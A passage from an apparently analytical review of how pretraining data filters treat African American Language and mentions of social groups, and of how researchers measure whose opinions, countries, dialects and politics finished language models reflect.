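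The detector was least accurate on the texts it scored highest. It responds to individual words, so abbreviations, search keywords and names such as "Lil Wayne" can raise a text's score. A page that contains little else keeps its high score, whereas a real story in AAL also contains many words shared by all varieties of English, which lower its score. The annotators also found texts in other varieties, including Hawaiian Creole, that share some features with AAL.

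Nobody seems to have checked the detector's results for FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu by hand. The estimate of one thirtieth still holds if real AAL makes up the same share of the labeled documents in both datasets. If that share is 40 percent in FineWeb but only 20 percent in FineWeb-Edu, the classifier kept real AAL at about one sixtieth of the average rate. If the shares are reversed, it kept real AAL at about one sixteenth of the average rate.

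The total amount of AAL is even less certain. The detector labeled a document AAL if AAL scored higher than the other three varieties, even if that score was below 0.5, as it was for nearly four-fifths of the documents labeled AAL in C4. The annotators read none of these low-scoring documents. They also read none that the detector had labeled as something else, so the number of AAL documents it missed is unknown.

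### Sixteen filters on AAL and mainstream English

The detector's errors also weaken the main test of filters in *Data Caricatures*. The paper compared 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that had an AAL score of at least 0.8 with as many that had a White-aligned score of at least 0.8. It ran 16 filters on both groups, including a language detector, toxicity classifiers, several reference classifiers and the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Thirteen of the filters gave the White-aligned documents higher average scores than the AAL documents. Nine of the 16 differences were statistically significant.

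In C4, however, the annotators found AAL features in only about 30 percent of texts that scored 0.8 or more. If the same is true of RedPajama-v2, most of the documents labeled AAL were not AAL but other text, such as lists of search keywords, which a good filter should reject in any dialect. The documents labeled AAL were also about a third shorter on average, which could have affected their scores.

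As with the student newspapers, average scores also can't show how much of each group's text a filter would keep.

This may help explain why two filters that used Wikipedia as a reference did not disfavor AAL. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a Wikipedia standard mainly preserves Standard American English. That claim and the filter results could both be true, because the mainstream group consisted of ordinary web pages, and a shop's product page may be no more like an encyclopedia than song lyrics are. Wikipedia also has many articles about musicians, so pages full of rappers' names might score fairly well. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

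The team ran a second test on AAL from three known types of source: 11,787 passages of transcribed conversation, 10,000 hip hop lyrics and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the conversations over the other sources, and 12 favored the tweets over the lyrics. This test had no mainstream texts for comparison, but it suggests that most of the filters don't simply reject AAL grammar. However, transcripts of everyday speech are rare online, so few reach the filters. The researchers concluded that the choice of sources may affect AAL's share of the data more than filtering does.

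*SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a dataset of queer slang, also suggests that quality filters may matter more than toxicity filters for text by a minority. It compares the Dolma pipeline's scores for each slang term with how well a billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing the term. The model's predictions were worse for terms with low quality scores, but had no significant relationship with toxicity scores. The paper suggests that quality filters had removed examples of the low-scoring terms from the training data. The correlation can't prove this, because unusual wording could on its own both lower a quality score and make a sentence hard to predict.

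### Lyrics, imitation and stereotypes

A corpus could contain plenty of AAL and still misrepresent how its speakers talk and write. About 12 percent of the documents labeled AAL in C4, and nearly 15 percent in the version without the blocklist, shared a run of at least eight tokens with published hip hop lyrics. This method counts some common phrases that match by chance and misses lyrics with different spellings. Hip hop is an important part of Black culture, but a model that learns AAL largely from lyrics learns a style of performance instead of ordinary conversation.

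Imitation is more common than lyrics. The annotators thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts with confirmed AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to have a human author. The rest included forum posts with exaggerated AAL features and advertisements in which companies imitated AAL on social media. Given the 42 percent confirmation rate, only about a fifth of the documents with scores of at least 0.5 contained AAL that sounded native (0.42 × 0.49 ≈ 0.21).

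Dialect is therefore a weak indicator of which texts African Americans wrote. Identifying authors by dialect wrongly includes people who imitate it and misses everything that African Americans write in mainstream English.

The blocklist also changed which features of AAL remained. The researchers used another program to look for 17 grammatical features. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common in C4 without the blocklist, but far less common with it. The researchers suggest that the blocklist may affect speakers from some regions and social classes more than others.

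The annotators judged 28.9 percent of the AAL texts in C4 to be inappropriate for a language model to generate, and 24.5 percent to reinforce stereotypes. For the version of C4 without the blocklist, the figures were 48.1 and 40.7 percent. The blocklist seems to have done some of what its users wanted. However, the annotators agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate and no better than chance about what was stereotypical, so other AAL speakers might give quite different figures.

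### Filters on mentions of people

Researchers can test filters on mentions of social groups without guessing the author's dialect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tests seven filters on web pages from August 2024. In five samples of about 100,000 documents each, the researchers used a program to find the names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, which also gave them each person's gender and origin. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed. The "post-colonial" groups include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

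| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

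Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasize that word lists and toxicity classifiers remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but these filters barely change the balance between the two. C4's word list kept 95.8 percent of mentions of Western women and 97.7 percent of those of Western men, a ratio of 0.98. The quality classifier trained on OpenWebText kept 66.9 percent for women and 55.4 percent for men, a ratio of 1.21. If the two filters act independently, a pipeline with both would increase women's share of mentions.

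Some of the difference in the word list's results is intended, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed. Other matches are probably mistakes. The five most frequent matches for C4's list included "dick", which is also a man's name, and the five for Hatebase included the phrase "married to". The benchmark applied the word lists to individual sentences, while C4's developers dropped any page that contained a match, so C4 will have lost more mentions than the table shows.

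*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) then tested four filters on sentences from the same web snapshot. It searched those sentences for gender and nationality terms as well as names. The fourth filter was HateBERT, a model trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse.

| Filter | Cisgender mentions flagged (%) | Transgender mentions flagged (%) | Central American mentions flagged (%) |
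|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 99.3 |
| Hatebase | 5.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The paper concludes that all the filters over-flag marginalized groups, but only C4's word list flagged mentions of transgender and Central American people at unusually high rates. The list contains the word "sex", so it would flag a sentence about the sex recorded at someone's birth.

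These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the filters flagged, according to the paper, so they are not removal rates. In the earlier benchmark, which did not select sentences this way, C4's word list removed at most 4.2 percent of the mentions of any group.

Such a sample can be misleading. Suppose the filters together flag 20 of 1,000 sentences that mention transgender people and 50 of 1,000 that mention cisgender people, and the word list flags 15 of the 20 and 25 of the 50. Among flagged sentences, the word list catches 75 percent of the transgender mentions and 50 percent of the cisgender ones. Yet it removes only 1.5 percent of all the transgender mentions, compared with 2.5 percent of the cisgender ones.

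The paper may also describe its sample inaccurately. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four rates for each group would add up to at least 100 percent, but the rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77.3 percent.

The paper doesn't give the number of sentences behind the 99.3 percent figure for Central America, but the other percentages imply at least 445, the smallest total at which one sentence rounds to 0.2 percent and two round to 0.4 percent. Many of these sentences may come from the same few websites, though the paper's confidence intervals treat each one as independent. A word list is unlikely to flag nearly every sentence in a varied set about a region, so much of this text may be pornography or copied advertising. The paper doesn't say whether the sentences are spam. Unless someone reads them, the figure is very weak evidence about how filters treat ordinary writing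 about Central America.

Two linguistics students also judged a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. Such sentences are more likely to be borderline, so the students might have kept a much smaller share of a random sample of flagged text. To estimate that share, the researchers would have to weight each type of sentence by how common it is. The two students differed on 15 percent of the sentences, and a more varied group might differ more.

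Some individual errors are still clear. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart, and all four filters let through an advertisement for sexual webcam shows.

### The case for removing toxic text

Developers have good reason to remove some of this material. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl, even after filtering. Most of the removed documents about lesbians and gay people that Dodge and colleagues read were sexual or offensive, and a model trained on a lot of such text could associate lesbians with pornography. Removing text about a group can therefore improve how a model represents that group. This argument is harder to make for removing text written by the group's own members.

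Quality filters cannot replace toxicity filters. In the benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the classifier trained on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences but at least 90 percent of those flagged by a word list or toxicity classifier. The classifier trained on OpenWebText kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69 percent of the flagged ones. Both classifiers kept flagged sentences at a higher rate, possibly because many of them come from news reports and other well-written pages.

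Toxicity classifiers have biases, and developers rarely report whom those biases affect. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier single out Dolma's developers as an exception for testing their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English. Most of the recent reports don't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the filters, and developers increasingly rely on post-training to address harmful output.

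Developers could also label toxic text instead of deleting it. According to the survey, the developers of Llama 3 did this and used the labels at a later stage. This avoids losing text by or about minorities, but the model still learns from the abuse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, but its experiments concern repetitive or badly formed documents, so the finding may not apply to hate speech.

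## Measuring whose opinions, regions and dialects a finished model serves

Anyone who can use a model can question it, even if its developer keeps the training data and filters secret. Researchers have therefore given finished models opinion polls, quizzed them about different countries and tested them on the same problems in different dialects.

### Giving a model an opinion poll

The usual method began with OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they showed nine models each question with lettered options and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next token. They excluded the option to refuse, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, and compared each model's distribution of answers with those of 60 groups,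 such as Democrats or people over 65.

Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered options,

*W* = Σ |*F*model(*k*) − *F*group(*k*)|,

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at option *k* or earlier. With *N* options, *W* can be at most *N* − 1, so the score for a question is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1). A group's score is the average over all questions.

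Suppose a poll asks how much people worry about crime. The table shows invented answers, in percent, from one group and four models, with the resulting scores.

| Answer | Group | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 40 | 10 | 10 | 25 | 100 |
| A fair amount | 30 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Not much | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| Not at all | 10 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
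| Wasserstein score | | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 |

In Model A's distribution, 30 percentage points of probability are one step away from where they are in the group's, so *W* = 0.3 and the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.90. In Model B's, the same 30 points are three steps away, so *W* = 0.9 and the score is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70.

The last row uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) chose for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. If *P* and *G* are the model's and the group's shares for an option and *M* is the average of the two, the distance is

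√(½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *G* log₂(*G*/*M*)),

and the score is 1 minus this distance. It ignores the order of the options, so it hardly distinguishes Model A from Model B. The dataset from that paper, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The Anthropic model that the team tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

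Model C splits its answers evenly and so contains no information about the group, yet it scores higher than Model D, which always gives the group's most popular answer. This problem also occurs with real data. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an even split was on average 0.58 away from Americans' answers to 59 economic questions from Pew, each with four options. If that distance counts steps between options, the even split would score about 0.81. The models in OpinionQA that had only been pretrained scored between 0.78 and 0.83 for people at different income levels. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but scores like these are weak evidence that a model has learned anyone's opinions.

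OpenAI's text-davinci-003, an early assistant, scored only about 0.70. Like Model D, it usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, so its low score partly reflects that concentration rather than unusual views. The differences between groups were small. The base model ada scored 0.833 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.807 for those with $100,000 or more. The order was reversed for text-davinci-003, which scored 0.692 and 0.708, and post-training may be the reason. All nine models' answers were relatively far from the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

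### Which groups current models resemble

The most detailed recent results come from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions from the European Social Survey. The survey had been answered by 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times in English, took its most common answer, and scored how close that was to each person's answer, with 1 for a perfect match.

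When scores were averaged over the ten models, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest. The gap was 0.09, a little under half a step on a five-point question. Protestants scored 0.05 above Muslims, and people who found it easiest to live on their income scored 0.04 above those who found it hardest. Scores also rose with education, and women scored 0.01 above men. The national differences remained almost unchanged when the researchers reweighted each country to have the same mix of ages, incomes, religions and other traits as the whole sample, so something else about the countries must account for most of them.

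Some of the religious gap probably comes from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples. Most of the models either refused to answer these or answered in favor of equal rights.

The overall scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest, 0.745, and GPT-5.5 had one of the lowest, 0.581. But Opus 4.7 tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never far from anyone's answer, so its higher score doesn't show that it represents Europeans better than GPT-5.5 does.

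Outside Europe, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found a pattern much like the one from 2023. The models it tested matched public opinion more closely in the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt.

Rankings of groups tend to be more stable than their scores. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave OpinionQA to seven reward models, which rate answers during post-training. The groups' scores depended mostly on the model, but the models ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. This agreement could partly be an effect of the scoring method, because a group whose answers are evenly spread will be close to any model whose answers are also evenly spread.

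### Errors in polling a model

Models can respond to the layout of a question instead of its content. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) calculates how a model would score on the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social axis, if it always picked the first option. That option is normally "strongly disagree". The model would score 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 out of 10 towards "authoritarian" on the social axis, even though it had not processed any of the propositions. Researchers can remove this error by averaging over different option orders. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options and changed the prompt template, and their main results held.

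Question wording also matters. People tend to agree with whatever a questioner proposes, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models for this by asking the same question in five ways, including "Do you agree that…?", "Do you disagree that…?" and a neutral choice between two options. A model without the bias would give equivalent answers to all five.

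*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that a prompt can be better by one standard and worse by another. To see how, suppose 60 percent of a group favor a policy. A model that answers "yes" for every member is right for 60 percent of them but makes the group look unanimous. One that answers "yes" at random 60 percent of the time reproduces the group's split but is right for only 52 percent of members (0.6² + 0.4²).

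Model refusals are like nonresponse in a poll of people. In the European study, refusal rates ranged from 0.8 percent for Mistral Large to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. This made the models comparable but removed some of the questions on which the models might differ most from the public. Reasoning models may be especially prone to refuse. When *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four experiments on political opinion, four of the five reasoning models gave too few answers in at least two of them.

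Multiple choice also forces a model to take a side that it might avoid in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would carry over to ordinary chats, and later research hasn't settled this. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values, cites one study in which models resembled particular cultures more strongly without fixed options and another in which the two formats gave fairly consistent results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both formats, because multiple choice makes models easy to compare and free text is closer to how people use them. But free text adds its own error, because a person or a program has to sort the replies into categories. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, a language model sorted the replies and agreed only moderately well with an expert (a kappa of 0.66).

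### Default answers and answers on behalf of a group

A model whose own answers resemble those of Americans may still be able to describe what Russians think. Durmus and colleagues tested this by adding "How would someone from Russia respond to this question?" to the prompt. The answers moved towards Russian opinion on average, but sometimes went far past it. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when answering for a Russian. About 31 percent of both Russians and Americans give that answer.

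The form of the prompt makes a large difference to how closely a model's answers match a population's. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models, in seven languages, 101 questions based on the World Values Survey in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the matching population's, compared with asking the plain question in English. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

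| Model | Translation only | User's country stated | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, but even GPT-5.4 reduced its original distance of 0.343 by only about a fifth. The gains were largest on subjects on which countries have well-known reputations, such as religion and gender roles, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy. Gemini's result is less certain because it gave usable answers to only 79 percent of the prediction prompts.

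Translation alone did little here, as Durmus and colleagues had also found. But *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* reports that using the local language helped in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons. That study asked models to state the percentage of people who would choose each answer, rather than to answer the questions themselves, and a count of improvements doesn't show how large they were.

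Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models and the assistants built from them are good at different tasks. They tested three pairs, including two from the Olmo 3 family, whose base models were trained on Dolma 3. When the 32-billion-parameter Olmo models answered as members of the public, the base model's answers were 0.44 away from the real distribution and the assistant's were 0.64 away, which is worse than an even split. When the researchers asked for percentages instead, the base model was 0.46 away and the assistant 0.35. The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size when answering as members of those groups, while the assistants roughly doubled them.

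An assistant can therefore have fairly accurate information about a group and still caricature it. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 out of 100 when estimating the opinions of Americans under 30 and 92.1 for those over 65. Every model in the original OpinionQA study had represented the over-65 group poorly by default. Among education levels, Claude 3.5's lowest score was 88.8, for people who had not finished high school.

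### What models know about different countries

Questions of fact avoid some of these difficulties because they have correct answers. But a wrong answer to a question in Yorùbá about Nigeria could mean that the model doesn't know the fact or that it can't read Yorùbá well enough. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) varied the country and the language separately. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The team asked the same questions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in those four languages and in English. The table shows the average accuracy of eight models in two of the languages.

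| Language of the question | Nigeria (%) | United Kingdom (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 49 | 50 |
| Yorùbá | 11 | 28 | 27 |

Switching from English to Yorùbá reduced the models' correct answers by nearly half whichever country the question was about, so the 30-point gap between countries in English must have another cause. Even GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, which scored between 66 and 79 percent on the British and American questions, scored no more than 31 percent on the Nigerian questions in any language. Letting models answer in English when the question was in Yorùbá raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

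However, 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report. A model that never learned that report could miss most of them, so the gap may reflect a few missing documents rather than general ignorance of Nigeria. The team also used an AI research assistant to find the British and American answers, and this may have favored figures that are easy to find online.

Results from a larger set of English questions about all 54 African countries make a single missing report a less likely explanation. The team's best model correctly answered 98 percent of the questions on politics and 96 percent on culture, but only 26 percent on statistics. Models also do poorly on numerical questions about other places. Afolabi and colleagues cite a test on American counties in which accuracy was 56.8 percent on narrative questions and under 15.5 percent on numerical ones.

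The high score on culture also depends on how the test measures cultural knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS 120B chose the right option on 89.9 percent of multiple-choice questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria. When it had to answer 59 questions in its own words, human judges rated only two answers (3.4 percent) fully correct. Most models did no better in English than in Igbo, so language wasn't the main obstacle.

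Web search can fill only some of the gaps. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of cultural facts from local sources, search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Lite by 4 to 5 points but left DeepSeek-V3.2 at 18.5 percent. Local facts often appear only on sites that search engines index poorly, and models did not always use the search results well.

Averages can hide regional gaps. *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts from Wikipedia, found that models consistently did worst on Africa and Asia, but 78 percent of its questions concern North America, so the overall score barely reflects those weaknesses. The gap between the best and worst regions can also exaggerate differences. *CultureForest* (2026) reports such gaps for 5,378 questions on cultural norms in 53 countries and regions, or about 100 questions each. If a model had the same 70 percent chance of success everywhere,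 its score for each region would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. The best and worst of the 53 regions would then typically be about 20 points apart by chance.

There is some evidence that models know more about a culture than they show in its language. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in 13 languages other than English. They estimated each model's ability on a log-odds scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions, and calculated

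knowledge gap = (local − English ability on cultural questions) − (local − English ability on general questions).

The second bracket is meant to remove the effect of a model being worse at the language. For Chinese, the average gap was 0.48 − (−0.44) = 0.92. The gap was positive for 98 percent of model-language pairs, including many where the model got more cultural questions right in English.

Translation could explain part of this result. The cultural questions were originally in the local language and the general ones in English, so each set may have lost something in translation. *NaijaFacts* doesn't have this problem, because the same people wrote its questions for all three countries. The same subtraction on its averages, with the British and American questions in place of general ones, gives about 0.3 for Yorùbá. That is still positive but much smaller, and it rests on few independent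 facts.

### The same problem in two dialects

Researchers can test the effect of dialect more directly by writing the same problem in two dialects. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested models on pairs of mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning problems, written in mainstream American English and African American Language (AAL), with about 300 pairs per test condition. Models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, including GPT-5.5, all did worse on the AAL versions. In a comparison of nine smaller models, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

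One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It tends to cut unfamiliar spellings into more pieces, and the AAL texts in a set of tweets needed slightly more tokens per word than their mainstream versions. Elle therefore fed the nine models single characters. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Splitting words differently at the time of use doesn't remove the gap, but the tokenizer could still contribute to it through training, because the models learned from text it had split.

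Elle then examined how the base versions of these models would learn from each text. During training, a program computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust the model's parameters to predict a text better. The cosine similarity between two texts' gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The AAL and mainstream versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two different problems in mainstream English. The models also predicted AAL less well, with a loss about 0.56 nats per token higher, which corresponds to a perplexity about 75 percent higher (*e*^0.56 ≈ 1.75).

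The gradient result shows that wording influenced the direction of learning more than content did. Deleting 15 percent of the characters in a mainstream text had nearly the same effect (0.36), so the effect isn't specific to dialect. Some of the difference in direction could come from the model learning AAL grammar, which it can't learn from a mainstream text, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that AAL is harder to learn from.

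Speakers of some dialects nevertheless rate models highly. In *The Hrunting of AI*, Li and de Wynter (2026) gave models 1,000 requests in each of several dialects. The requests included conversation, school mathematics, cooking and programming. Three native speakers of each dialect checked whether the responses were in the right dialect, accurate, complete and grammatical. The table shows the percentage of responses that passed every check.

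| Dialect | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL | 96.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 79.8 |
| Yorkshire | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.2 |
| Geordie (Newcastle) | 71.0 | 53.3 | 64.4 | 56.0 |
| Cornish English | 58.3 | 29.3 | 55.1 | 18.7 |

Speakers of AAL and Yorkshire English rated over 92 percent of the responses as high quality, except for Qwen3 8B's responses in AAL. This doesn't contradict the accuracy gap. Li and de Wynter told the models which dialect to use and gave them the list of checks in advance, which an ordinary user wouldn't do. They also had no mainstream English version of each request for comparison. A model could pass 95 percent of these checks in AAL and still solve 3 percent fewer problems than it would in mainstream English.

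The low ratings for Cornish English are less certain, because its three judges agreed with one another much less than the judges for AAL and Yorkshire English did. A common complaint was that a model had replied in Cornish, a Celtic language, instead of the English dialect. Geordie and Yorkshire English are closely related, but their ratings differed, which suggests that results for one dialect can't be assumed to apply to its neighbors.

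### From a gap to its cause

None of these tests can show that a quality filter caused a gap. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, distinguish knowledge bias, which comes mainly from pretraining data, from alignment bias, which comes from later training that affects how a model uses its knowledge. Either can cause a wrong answer, and a gap from pretraining has several possible causes. A model might fail to give Nigeria's fertility rate because no crawler fetched the report, because text extraction garbled the table, because a filter removed the page, or because the figure appeared too few times for the model to memorize it. Post-training could also have made the model less likely to give a number when its confidence is low.

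The dialect results have the same limitation. AAL's scarcity in filtered corpora is a plausible reason for the gap, but Elle trained no models and states that the experiments can't show when in training the disparities arise. A model trained on unfiltered web text might also do worse on AAL, since AAL is rare there too.

How close a group's opinions are to a model's answers is a poor guide to how much of the training text that group wrote. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave lower scores to student newspapers from rural counties, yet Wightman and colleagues found that Europeans living on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in cities, towns or suburbs. Both results can be right, because the filter test used American teenagers' writing and the survey measured European adults' opinions. Europeans who spent the least time online were also closer to the models than average,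 although they presumably write very little of the web.

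## Comparing the politics of training data with the politics of models

A model whose output favors higher welfare spending could have learned this from pretraining text or from the answers and preferences used in post-training. Researchers can compare the opinions in a model's output with those in its training text only if the developer has released that text. The most thorough comparison so far is in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026).

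### Left- and right-leaning documents

The team chose three families of open models whose corpora share no datasets. Pythia was trained on The Pile, Falcon 2 on RefinedWeb, and Olmo 3 on Dolma 3 and then Dolmino 3, a smaller and more selective mix used in a stage called mid-training. The team also examined two sets of post-training data for Olmo 3. One contains example answers for the model to imitate in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other contains pairs of better and worse answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answers more likely.

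They excluded code and mathematics, drew random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, and kept the English ones. Two open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labeled each document left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning. The models were prompted to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "estate tax" or "death tax"), policy positions, and what a text emphasizes or omits. If only one model labeled a document as leaning left or right, that label was used, and if the two models chose opposite sides, Gemma's label was used.

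| Text | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 DPO data | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

Over 90 percent of documents in every dataset are neutral, mostly because they aren't about politics. Of the political documents in the pretraining corpora, 62 to 72 percent lean left.

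The classifier probably understates this left-leaning majority. On 2,923 articles from popular US news sites, it identified 75 percent of those human annotators rated right-leaning, but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates, the true ratio would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77 (1.77 × 0.75 / 0.59). It did better on 145 political documents from Dolma, identifying 89 percent of the right-leaning and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. The reported error rates imply that it labeled about ten left-leaning documents as right-leaning and only two right-leaning documents as left-leaning.

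False alarms, where the classifier labels a neutral document as partisan, are harder to assess. They occurred in 14 percent of the neutral news articles. The rate must be far lower in Dolma 3, where only 6 percent of all documents received a partisan label, but even a 2 percent rate would mean that nearly a third of those labels were wrong. The 145 documents from Dolma can't be used to estimate the rate, because none of them were neutral.

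The ratio also depends on where the center is. The prompt equates left with Democratic or progressive views and right with Republican or conservative ones. A British page in favor of public healthcare could therefore count as left-leaning, although public healthcare has cross-party support in Britain. Equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents would not necessarily represent the public either, and Ceron and colleagues say they do not recommend aiming for an equal split.

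As a check, the team counted documents from 94 popular US news outlets. Outlets with more left-leaning than right-leaning articles supplied 85 percent of these documents in Dolma 3 and 86 percent in RefinedWeb. The check adds little, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79 percent) are left-leaning by that definition. The team describes the check as independent of the classifier, but seems to have counted only documents that the classifier had already labeled left- or right-leaning.

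### Eight policy issues in data and models

The researchers compared corpora with models by measuring the stance of both on eight broad policies. For the models, they used 239 statements from online quizzes that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. They wrote six versions of each statement, including a negation and a reversal, combined these with 12 prompts, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A model's score for a policy runs from −1 if it always opposes the policy to 1 if it always supports it.

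For the corpora, GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the corpus's score is

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*).

RefinedWeb's sample has 839 documents in favor of more environmental protection and 217 against, so its score is (839 − 217)/(839 + 217) = 0.59. The team's document counts give the following scores for two of the corpora.

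| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (such as minority and LGBTQ+ rights) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (such as budget cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (such as deregulation) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

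These scores are less precise than they look. Two human annotators agreed closely on environmental protection (kappa 0.89) but only moderately on restrictive financial policy (0.48).

The researchers then calculated the correlation between the eight scores of each model and the eight scores of its training text.

| Model | Text | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
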